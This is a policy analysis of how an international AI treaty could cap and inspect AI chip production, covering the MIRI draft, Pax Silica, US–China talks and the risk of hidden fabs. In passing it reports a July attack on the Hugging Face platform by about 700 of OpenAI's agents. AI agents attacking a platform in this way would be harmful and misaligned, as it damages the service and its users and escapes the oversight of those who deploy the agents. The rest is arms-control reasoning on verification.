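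The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. The treaty's inspections had ended long before, after 13 years. An agreement meant to last until superintelligence can be built safely would need inspections with no end date.

The IAEA's work offers a closer parallel because it covers a supply chain with many stages and types of equipment. The agency also publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect. Chip companies could design new fabs the same way, for instance by putting the scrap store and the shipping area where inspectors could watch both without seeing the production process. Scher and colleagues cite their precedents as evidence that governments can carry out such measures, and argue separately that the measures would work for AI.

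### How much a production cap could do

Paragraph 7 of Article VI allows the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, to limit total annual production of AI chips. The limit should leave room for replacing old chips and for modest expansion. Its purpose is to stop a country from building up so much capacity that it could develop superintelligence quickly after leaving the agreement. Both governments would have to agree on the limit, and production would stay uncapped if they didn't. The draft doesn't propose a number or a method for dividing the total between countries or companies.

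If S is the world's stock in H100-equivalents, L is the life of a chip in years and g is the permitted growth rate, the annual limit would be:

limit = S × (1/L + g)

If the stock were 10 million H100-equivalents, chips lasted five years and the stock could grow 5% a year, the formula would allow 2.5 million new H100-equivalents a year, with 2 million for replacements and 0.5 million for growth. This would be a severe cut from current output. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. With a more realistic stock of 45 million, the formula would allow 11.25 million a year, and Broadcom would use 8 million of that at its third-quarter rate.

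The limit would have to count computing capacity rather than the number of chips. If it allowed 2 million replacement chips and all of them were as fast as Broadcom's, which averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each that quarter, they would add 5 million H100-equivalents to the stock.

The formula also assumes that the same number of chips wears out every year, which is unlikely after a period of rapid growth. If the stock had tripled every year on the way to 10 million, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, about 6.7 million H100-equivalents would be less than a year old and only about 83,000 would be in their fifth year. A fixed allowance of 2 million replacements a year would then let the stock grow to nearly 15 million by the third year, even with no allowance for growth. Article V already requires a certificate for every chip destroyed, so the Executive Council could avoid this by allowing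 one new H100-equivalent for each one that inspectors had seen destroyed.

A cap would do most to delay very large training runs. Suppose one country holds 4 million of the 10 million H100-equivalents, breaks the agreement openly and trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, ten times Aguirre's cap. The table assumes that its chips run at half their peak 16-bit speed, since training rarely reaches the peak, and that they can all work on one run:

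| Country's stock | Time to reach 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 4 million, at the start | 58 days |
| 4.6 million, after three years of 5% growth | 51 days |
| 32 million, after three years of doubling | 7 days |

With the cap, other governments would have about seven weeks to respond instead of one. The cap would make little difference for smaller runs, because the country could reach 10^26 FLOP within 14 hours using the chips it had at the start.

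The agreement also guards against breakout through its withdrawal rules. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, a country must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and cooperate with steps to ensure that it cannot go on to develop superintelligence. A cap protects against a country that leaves without following these rules, and would add little if every departing country followed them.

The wording of paragraph 7 also doesn't quite match its purpose. It refers to "excess chip production capacity" but limits only output, so a country could comply while half its fabs stood idle, then run them all after withdrawing. The approval rule for equipment addresses this problem more directly, although it would not remove machines installed before the agreement began. New wafers take months to finish, so other governments would have some time to react before the extra chips appeared.

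Hidden projects are a different matter. At half speed, the number of H100s needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days is:

10^26 / (0.5 × 989 × 10^12 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 26,000

The world's plants would make that many in under four days if they produced 2.5 million a year. A violator would need about 260 chips, less than an hour's output, to reach the draft's own training limit of 10^24 FLOP. A country could send either number to a secret data centre and still comply with the production cap.

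Without tracking, inspectors might not know whether the world had kept to the cap. If 75% of dies work, fabs have to print about 3.3 million dies to get 2.5 million good ones. An error of one percentage point in the yield estimate would hide about 33,000 dies, more than enough for the 10^26 FLOP run. If inspectors could roughly count the wafers the main plants used, a cap alone could still slow the growth of the world's stock and leave fewer chips to guard in future, but inspectors could not tell where any particular chip had gone. Tracking alone could reveal missing chips, but it would not stop a country from building up a huge declared stock and then using it openly.

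### Why the draft allows production to continue

A ban on making new AI chips would be simpler to enforce. Inspectors would not need to know production yields or track deliveries, and any AI chip leaving a plant would be a violation, just as any banned missile was under the INF Treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that a ban would reduce the risk of diversion, and keep it as an alternative in case monitoring and anti-smuggling measures prove infeasible.

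The drafters prefer to let production continue because chips are valuable for uses the agreement permits, such as running existing models. This is a strong argument, since a production ban would gradually end those uses too. If chips last five years and are not replaced, the stock of 10 million would be gone within five years. The drafters also point out that a ban would still require inspectors to confirm that plants had closed or were making other chips. That argument is weaker, because checking whether a plant makes any AI chips is much easier than accounting for every AI chip it makes.

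MIRI accepts that letting chip production continue makes breakout easier. It estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled both the chips and the supply chain. MIRI is optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough without dismantling them. Someone less confident that governments would act within a few weeks has good reason to prefer a strict cap or a ban.

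### How the text changed

When Scher presented the early version in August 2025, members had to declare any set of chips above eight H100-equivalents. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared the next month on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the threshold at 16. MIRI published the full paper in November 2025. The table compares the website text with the paper and with the shorter account in MIRI's summary:

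| | Website text, September 2025 | Paper, November 2025 | Summary, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who monitors plants | A new international agency | Members, coordinated by the technical body | The technical body |
| Annual production limit | None | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Moving chips under Article V | 14 days' notice and a chance to observe | 14 days' notice, approval and a chance to observe | Oversight, without details |
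| Equipment transfers between members | Agency approval after a risk assessment | Consensus of the Executive Council after a risk assessment | Technical body's approval |
| Covered cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents in speed | Above 16 in speed or memory | Above 16 H100-equivalents |

The largest change is in who controls the agreement. The website text has a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority vote, so no single country could block a shipment of lithography machines. The paper gives both the United States and China the power to block one. This may make it easier for them to join, but other chip-making countries would lose their vote on equipment they may need.

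The production limit and a proposal for hardware that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance both first appear in the paper. Both would help in a breakout, and a breakout matters more in an agreement that rests on two rival powers. One version of the paper adds the caveat about China's domestic supply chain.

The shorter versions leave out the limit on chip production. The abstract of the conference version, published in July 2026, mentions limits on training, chip tracking and checks on chip use. MIRI's summary of a suggested path to an agreement begins with the United States and China each tracking its own AI hardware and sharing limited information. They would later disclose more about their systems, notify each other of major training runs and test ways of verifying limits on training.

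## What governments have agreed about chip supply by late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to take the first step that MIRI suggests. By early December 2026, the United States was working with friendly countries, through a group called Pax Silica, to secure the supply of everything needed to build AI. Separately, it was talking to China about the dangers of AI, but it kept its chip export controls out of those talks.

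The table compares both lines with two of the drafts. The San Francisco Declaration is Pax Silica's newest text.

| | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement | San Francisco Declaration | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Proposal | Signed, November 2026 | Incident channel agreed, September 2026 |
| China takes part | Yes | Not expected | No | Yes |
| Reports on chips | Every new chip | Transfers of advanced chips | None | None |
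| Outsiders enter fabs | Inspectors | Auditors, at random | No | No |
| Limit on production | Allowed | None | None | None |
| Limit on who may buy | Presumption of denial to non-members | Buyers must meet safety standards | Each country's own rules | Outside the talks |

### Pax Silica

Seven countries founded Pax Silica on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The declaration they signed was non-binding, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. VOA reported that the US State Department wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes the aim as building a coalition that can compete with China on AI supply chains.

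The State Department seems to choose members for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money. Pax Silica covers all of these in one initiative, whereas earlier US efforts dealt with minerals, chips and networks separately.

Pax Silica had 21 members by June 2026, including the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Part of the difference is Taiwan, which the Atlantic Council had described as a partner that had not signed. The Netherlands also stayed out at first but joined in June, according to CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains*. Bean reports that critics call the group unfocused and too centred on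 the United States.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten participants signed the declaration on 15 November 2026: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's release with the full text.

Most of the text defines what the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, materials, knowledge and components that AI supply chains depend on, and the means of producing them. They qualify if their theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile actor would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, communications and energy systems. AI chips and fabs fit the definition of sensitive technologies, though the text names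 neither. It sets no performance threshold, so each government can decide which chips are sensitive.

The declaration does not specify its legal status, but it is worded as a political commitment. Its signatories are called "participants", and they affirm and declare, whereas the parties to a treaty would accept duties. No clause covers ratification, withdrawal or breaches. The participants resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation, security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI.

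If 2,000 AI chips disappeared from a warehouse in Singapore on their way to a data centre, American officials could reasonably ask Singapore for help, because the signatories have reaffirmed the importance of cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies". But Singapore would not have to keep a record of the chips, admit investigators or tell the other signatories about the loss. Under Belfield's agreement, the last recorded holder would be responsible for the missing chips. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would have approved the delivery and would know it never arrived.

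Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important governments because they are home to TSMC and ASML, were missing from the signing. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State who leads Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). It is unclear whether they did.

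The signatories also want "diversified" supply chains, with more capability spread across their own countries, which would make the drafts harder to carry out. Every plan to inspect fabs depends on there being few of them, and each additional fab would need its own inspectors. New fabs in these countries would still be easier to inspect than fabs in a country outside any agreement.

The Emirates show how much computing capacity could grow within the group. The National reported that in 2025 the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That is enough power for about 4 million H100 chips, at 1.2 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. The declaration does not require the Emirates to report how many chips the campus receives. Donald Trump may now obstruct such projects, since he said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build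 data centres abroad.

When asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA. A treaty on chip production would need China's participation, so a supply group that Beijing regards as directed against it is a poor place to start negotiating one.

### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent also wanted both countries to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers,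 according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

Six days later, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI to be held in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By mid-November the channel was still not working, and communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

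Even a working channel would carry little information about chips, because it is meant for reporting events like the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by some 700 of OpenAI's agents. A government could promptly report every such incident without disclosing its chip output.

American officials also kept chip trade out of the September talks. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI discussions. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), a Hungarian report, cites Reuters as reporting that the United States and China had not discussed the controls.

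As long as export controls stay outside the dialogue, American officials cannot use it to offer China easier access to American chips, and to the machines that make them, in exchange for Chinese production figures. That access is their best offer because China would gain most from it, and Belfield would trade access to chips for monitoring. Trump did not sound interested in such an exchange in September, when he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up American AI to China.

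### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The understanding that Bessent announced would bar AI from taking major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Press accounts do not make clear whether the dialogue planned for November took place.

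The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. His tone had changed since September, but he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would start or how the rules would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The guardrails could in principle be anything from a shared list of safety tests to a limit on chip production.

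Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor the Chinese account of their meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The new rules restrict who may use existing chips but do not limit how many chipmakers can produce.

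Trump's position on sales was also unsettled. He suggested in a television interview that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. In Washington he said he would accept selling China no chips, but warned that the Chinese would then "make them themselves", a risk Belfield also acknowledged.

### The Safe AI Forum paper

Scholars from China and the United States have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by twelve researchers from the two countries and elsewhere for the non-profit Safe AI Forum, examines how China and the United States might check each other's promises. It argues that verification would widen the scope for cooperation, because each side could be more confident that the other was keeping its word.

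They start from the premise that a general goal has to become a concrete claim that somebody can check. For example, "we trained no model above 10^26 FLOP this year" would qualify, but "we develop AI responsibly" would not. They discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

The abstract does not mention chip production, but the three labels also suit checking a fab. Suppose a fab claims to have made no more than 50,000 working AI dies in a month. Under oversight, inspectors would visit, count wafers and test scrap. For a proof, the fab's test machines could sign each result, and the fab could then prove cryptographically that the total was no more than 50,000 without revealing its yield. Infrastructure might mean sealed cameras and meters that both governments had examined before installation.

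Each method has a weakness that another can cover. A cryptographic proof would keep the yield confidential, but it would count only the dies that went through the signing machines, so a fab could evade it by removing wafers before testing. Sealed cameras on the route to the test machines could expose this, though inspectors would have to check the cameras from time to time.

Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they present none as ready for use. They say finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. They intend the paper to help the two countries prepare for more capable AI, which may require more ambitious measures.

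### Are production limits premature?

The US and Chinese governments are not discussing anything close to a cap on chip production. The Asia Society, a US non-profit, expects negotiations to take at least one to two years and to produce a flexible set of arrangements, such as channels between technical experts, rather than a single arms-control treaty. One obstacle, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, is that many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI safety but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

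China also has a reason to refuse a cap. The Straits Times reported in September that China has objected to AI safety measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. If a cap let each country replace only the chips it already had, a country with a tenth of the world's stock would stay at a tenth. A cap that gave China a larger share would reduce the American lead, which Trump has promised to keep.

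Other analysts think smaller steps could make a later agreement easier. An advisory board to the United Nations has suggested that verification could begin with tracking computing hardware and later move to controls built into it, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. The US think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A government that already counted its chips would have much less to build if it later agreed to a cap.

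Pax Silica could take one of these steps, tracking shipments of high-bandwidth memory, without China. The three companies that make this memory have their headquarters in South Korea and the United States, which both signed the San Francisco Declaration. Its supply chain working group could ask the companies to report their shipments, which would give governments a rough count of new AI chips without anyone entering a TSMC fab. The count would not include chips built with Chinese memory.

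Exchanging figures with China would be harder, because the United States could use data on China's AI chip output to judge how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them. American output is less of a secret, since Nvidia publishes its revenue and analysts estimate its sales. Even a modest exchange of totals would therefore disadvantage China more than the United States, unless the United States gave something in return.

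Each government could limit what it reveals by first giving the other only a hash of its detailed production records, then releasing the records some years later, when they were less sensitive. The hash would expose any later changes, but it would not prove that the records were accurate to begin with, so inspectors would still need other evidence.

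## Which plants to inspect, and whether any could be missed

Inspectors can account only for chips from plants they know about and may enter. Most of the proposals start with the fabs that make processors, and few cover the rest of the supply chain. The table includes a newer idea, the "hardwired pause", which a group of researchers outline in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Under this pause, governments would stop plants from making chips that can train models but still allow chips that can only run approved ones. A dash in the table means the proposal has no specific rule for that stage.

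| Proposal | Processor fabs | Memory fabs | Packaging | Testing | Server assembly | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Monitoring | – | Custody of dies | – | – | Sales tracked |
| Miotti treaty, 2023 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Inspection | Transfer records | Transfer records | – | Transfer records | Tracking |
| Secure Chips Agreement, 2024 | Reports, audits | – | Audits | Audits | Audits | – |
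| Aguirre, 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Approval |
| Hardwired pause, 2026 | No training chips | – | – | – | – | Controls |

Only the MIRI draft would have monitors at memory fabs. The other schemes depend more heavily on the yield that the processor fab reports.

Scher and colleagues suggest starting with memory, processor dies, the later production steps and key inputs such as EUV machines, which is nearly the whole supply chain. A treaty body with few staff would have to choose among these. Processor and memory fabs are a better place to start than server assembly plants because there are fewer of them and they take years to build. Inspectors would easily recognise an AI server at an assembly plant, but there are many server builders and they can move their work.

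### How few plants there are

Scher and colleagues support this approach with figures from 2025. TSMC had about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, probably only two or three plants could run its five-nanometre process, and two or three companies dominated HBM. They conclude that the supply chain would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate".

The figure for the process has become outdated fastest. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of the five-nanometre process, but their successor, Rubin, uses TSMC's three-nanometre process. Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Inspectors who visited only five-nanometre plants would already miss many of the most powerful new chips.

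Covering a second process need not add many sites, since TSMC runs both processes at one complex in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. That complex has several buildings, each comparable to a separate fab. Published counts of plants range from about three to nearly two dozen, partly because they differ in which processes they cover and whether they count such buildings separately.

New fabs outside Taiwan will raise the number of plants to inspect. TSMC began making four-nanometre chips, a version of the five-nanometre generation, at a plant in Arizona in late 2024, and Nvidia announced a year later that the plant had produced its first Blackwell wafer. Samsung has been building an advanced fab in Texas, and the Japanese company Rapidus aims to make two-nanometre chips from 2027.

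Even so, a treaty body would have far fewer sites to inspect than the IAEA does. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or between two and three per facility. A chip treaty might cover a few dozen sites, but some would need inspectors there all the time.

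The 90% figure covers all advanced processors, including those in phones, so it is not TSMC's share of AI chips. Most of the remainder comes from Samsung and Intel. Their home governments, South Korea and the United States, would probably have to join any treaty anyway, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC is a harder case.

The three main HBM makers each have several plants, spread across South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the United States, so inspecting them would take more than three sets of inspectors.

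Equipment is still the most concentrated stage. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. According to Mint, a machine ships in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The hardwired pause proposal would also use refined rare earths as a control point, since few countries supply them. Rare earths are a weaker control point because they go into so many other products that a shipment reveals little about chips. China also refines most of the world's supply, so this control would depend on Beijing's cooperation.

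Under a hardwired pause, plants could still make chips with one approved model built permanently into the circuits. Such chips exist already, but few customers want them while new models keep replacing old ones. As with a complete ban on AI chips, inspectors would only need to establish which designs a plant was making, not count its output. The researchers expect that governments could sustain such a pause for a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

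The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, also lists concentration among the reasons governments could verify the use of computation. It refers to the few companies that hold large amounts of computing power, which is separate from how many plants make the chips. Ownership could spread to hundreds of companies while production stayed in a few plants. In that case, a treaty that relied on the plants would still work, but one that relied on the biggest buyers would not.

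Scher and colleagues warn that both kinds of concentration are more likely to weaken the longer governments wait.

### China's own chips and memory

SMIC makes processors for Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a seven-nanometre process. It uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, an older type than EUV, because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China. A regime that tracked only EUV machines would therefore miss these chips.

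Estimates of China's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

Memory may be the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. Each 910C needs eight, so that would supply about 250,000 chips, less than half of Huawei's reported plan. Huawei could make up some of the difference with foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the United States restricted sales in December 2024.

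These are 2025 forecasts, and actual output in 2026 may have been quite different. They also leave out Cambricon and other Chinese designers. Kessler was defending American export controls, so he had a reason to favour a low figure, while Huawei benefits if foreign governments believe the controls have failed.

A 910C is about 0.8 times as fast as an H100, so the range of 250,000 to 600,000 chips is equivalent to 200,000 to 480,000 H100s for all of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped more than four times the higher figure in a single quarter. By this measure China's production is small, and a regime built on foreign suppliers would still cover most of the world's new computing capacity.

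China's existing stock of AI chips also depends on foreign suppliers. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The best Chinese models nevertheless score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. For a treaty, China's reliance on American chips matters more than the size of the computing gap, because Nvidia's chips pass through TSMC, where inspectors could count them.

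The comparison changes when a treaty limits training. Running at half speed, the chips in the low estimate of China's 2026 output would be enough for seven simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Only about 330 of the Chinese chips would be needed to reach the MIRI draft's training limit. Reports from TSMC and Nvidia would not reveal any of the Chinese chips.

Foreign suppliers therefore cannot substitute for inspectors in China. While memory is scarce, foreign makers of HBM could slow Chinese production by withholding it, but their ability to do so will shrink as CXMT and other Chinese companies improve.

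China could also find the MIRI draft unattractive because it might keep Chinese chipmakers behind their foreign competitors. Article VIII restricts "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips" without specifying whether this includes a company catching up with a process that others already use. If it does, SMIC would stay at seven nanometres while TSMC went on making three-nanometre chips. Negotiators could allow China to catch up to an agreed process, but other members would then have to accept that each Chinese fab could produce more computing capacity.

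### Could a state hide a fab?

A secret fab would be harder to hide than a secret data centre, because its builders would have to buy hundreds of specialised machines. Only a few companies make the most important types. An EUV machine needs spare parts and regular service from ASML, so a buyer can't easily cut contact with the company after delivery. Governments could compare suppliers' sales and service records with the list of declared plants, as Shavit proposed.

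Building a fab takes years, which would give intelligence services many chances to photograph the site. A finished fab needs very clean air, large amounts of purified water and a steady supply of electricity. A single EUV machine draws roughly a megawatt, so the ten machines in the earlier example would use 10 megawatts on their own. Satellites reliably detect data centres of that size, although a fab might look more like an ordinary factory.

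Staff would also be hard to conceal. An advanced fab employs thousands of people, including many engineers with rare skills. Foreign companies and former colleagues would notice if hundreds of these engineers changed jobs and stopped attending conferences. Whistleblowers could expose the plant too, although some states would make this very dangerous.

The IAEA has missed undeclared nuclear sites, which is a reason not to be too confident in such signs. However, a state can make uranium-enrichment centrifuges in its own workshops and start with a small number, whereas a fab needs almost a complete set of machines to finish even one wafer. A small secret fab would therefore show many of the same signs as a large one.

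The size of the violation still matters. If a wafer holds 60 dies and 75% of them work, the number of wafers a secret plant would have to finish is:

wafers = chips needed / (60 × 0.75)

| What the chips are for | Chips needed | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 260 | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 26,000 | 578 |
| A run well beyond today's frontier | 300,000 | 6,667 |

The last row follows Mint, which argues that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go far beyond current models. A secret plant making that many would need to run like a commercial one. Under the MIRI draft's stricter limit, an evader would need only six wafers. No state would build a plant for so few, because it could much more easily divert them from one it already had.

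Undeclared use of a known fab is therefore a greater danger than an unknown fab. The risk is highest in countries that already make advanced chips, where inspectors would have to check many plants whose owners say they make something else. The MIRI draft already covers such plants. Applying its rule to seven-nanometre production with DUV machines would add many more, because fabs often use these machines for ordinary products. Negotiators would have to decide how old a process must be for inspectors to ignore it.

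Governments might also disagree about whom to suspect. NIPP (2026), a paper from the US think tank National Institute for Public Policy, argues that treaties bind the United States more than China, because American courts and agencies would make companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It compares this expected cheating with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct during the Cold War. It also argues that China gains if everyone else slows down, because it is behind in AI models and hardware.

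NIPP has a reasonable case against a treaty that relies on each country's own enforcement, such as the Miotti treaty before its agency exists. The case against foreign inspectors is weaker, because they would check for violations that national authorities fail to stop. Even with inspectors, journalists, courts and whistleblowers would be more likely to expose a secret fab in the United States than in China. Chinese officials, however, could suspect American companies of taking part in classified programmes.

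### Would monitoring drive production into hiding?

In September 2026 The Economist warned that monitoring could encourage the market to conceal chip production, according to *Economist оценил возможность ограничения развития ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. The warning concerned a proposal from the previous year to sell all AI training chips with a built-in system that monitors their use. The magazine also suggested that enforcing limits on training could be harder than tracking nuclear weapons.

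72news.ru, a Russian news site that relayed the same story, shortened the warning to a risk of hidden production, which is a different problem. Catching a company that understates the output of a known plant is a job for the inspectors there, while finding a secret plant is mainly a job for intelligence services. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, which appears to be a reprint of the original article, describes safety measures as technically feasible and blames political disagreements for the difficulty of adopting them.

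The Economist cited The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, which according to ПРАЙМ found that such monitoring is possible but would require investment and research. The magazine was probably referring to *How To Make International AI Verification a Reality*, a memo dated 2 September 2026. The Future Society's *Research and insights* summarises the memo as a set of research priorities for countries outside the US–China race, which could build the verification technology needed for an agreement to slow AI. The summary does not mention secret fabs, so the warning about concealment seems to come from The Economist.

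The concern makes economic sense. If every legal chip reports on its owner, a chip that does not becomes more valuable to anyone with something to hide. Aguirre's locks and the MIRI draft's requirement to keep chips in declared data centres create the same incentive, as does any other rule that makes legal chips less useful.

However, a private company could not build a secret fab even if chips sold at a higher price. Only a government could supply the money, the land and protection from its own police, and a government that wanted secret chips would have military reasons to make them whether or not legal chips carried monitors. A black market would more likely sell chips taken from known plants or smuggled from legal buyers. Inspections could address diversion from plants, and a chain of custody could address smuggling.

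If American chips carried monitors that the United States controlled, Chinese buyers would have a good reason to prefer Huawei's chips, and Chinese companies could expand production outside the agreement openly rather than in secret. This is a strong argument for designing monitors that all the main powers trust, and for having them in both countries' chips from the start. The Future Society's idea of having countries outside the race do this work could help, since neither power would then have to trust its rival's engineers.

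On 6 November, The Future Society made recommendations for the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 30 countries and the European Union have endorsed. It advised governments to start by agreeing on rules they can verify and building the means to check them. A rule against undeclared fabs would be easier to verify than most, but governments would have to share intelligence.

### What closer inspection would expose

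Giving inspectors more access may expose more commercial and military secrets. A company like TSMC makes chips for competing customers, so an inspector could learn about its production methods and about designs that AMD, for example, would not want Nvidia to see. Advanced fabs may also make parts for weapons, and a rival country could use records of those orders to estimate how quickly an army is replacing its equipment. These risks would be greatest for Taiwan if the inspectors came from China, whatever Taiwan's legal position under a treaty.

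The access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying with an arms control agreement can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. Mark Daley applied their work to AI in August 2026 in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work take place in the same building.

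Daley also used a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from anything else, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors have to go inside to find out which. Daley placed large computing clusters between the two. Fabs belong there too, because they are as visible as silos, but nobody can tell from outside whether a wafer will become phone processors or AI chips.

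Several replies to the objection draw on experience with data centres. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. Harack also co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report whose scheme for data centres would keep the computations private.

This reply is less convincing for fabs. A data centre's secrets are mostly information, which cryptography can protect, but some of a fab's secrets are visible in the equipment and in how staff use it. The figures inspectors most need, yield and scrap, are also secret.

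Graded access is another possible answer. Article VII of the MIRI draft would let sensitive data centres have more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and stricter security during those visits. Article VI has no such provision for chip plants, though its annex on monitoring methods could add one. Scher and colleagues accept that different rules for different sites might make the agreement look unfair. Such an exception would also be risky at a chip plant, because a line that makes military chips could make AI chips too.

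Inspectors could also stay outside, as Soviet inspectors did under the INF Treaty at the Hercules company's plant in Utah. Chinese inspectors could likewise watch the exits of TSMC's plant in Arizona, with much less risk to its secrets. Watching the exits would be a poor way to count small chips, but it could help confirm that a plant had shut down.

Daley suggests "filterability", in which the monitoring system itself separates evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. At a fab, this could mean a sealed device that reports only whether the monthly total matched the declaration. He considers it unproven that such a system would work against a determined state.

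He also warns that the AI that helps a monitor find a prohibited training run can infer secrets from harmless-looking data, and that stored records may reveal more to future systems than to current ones. For example, someone who combined several years of a fab's monthly totals with satellite images and equipment sales could estimate how well the plant works. The inspected state therefore has to consider what its rival might learn from the data years later.

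According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a state will share sensitive information if it believes the risk of misuse is tolerable compared with the benefits of the agreement. A government that feared losing control of AI would accept more of that risk, and new fabs designed with inspection in mind would reveal less sensitive information.

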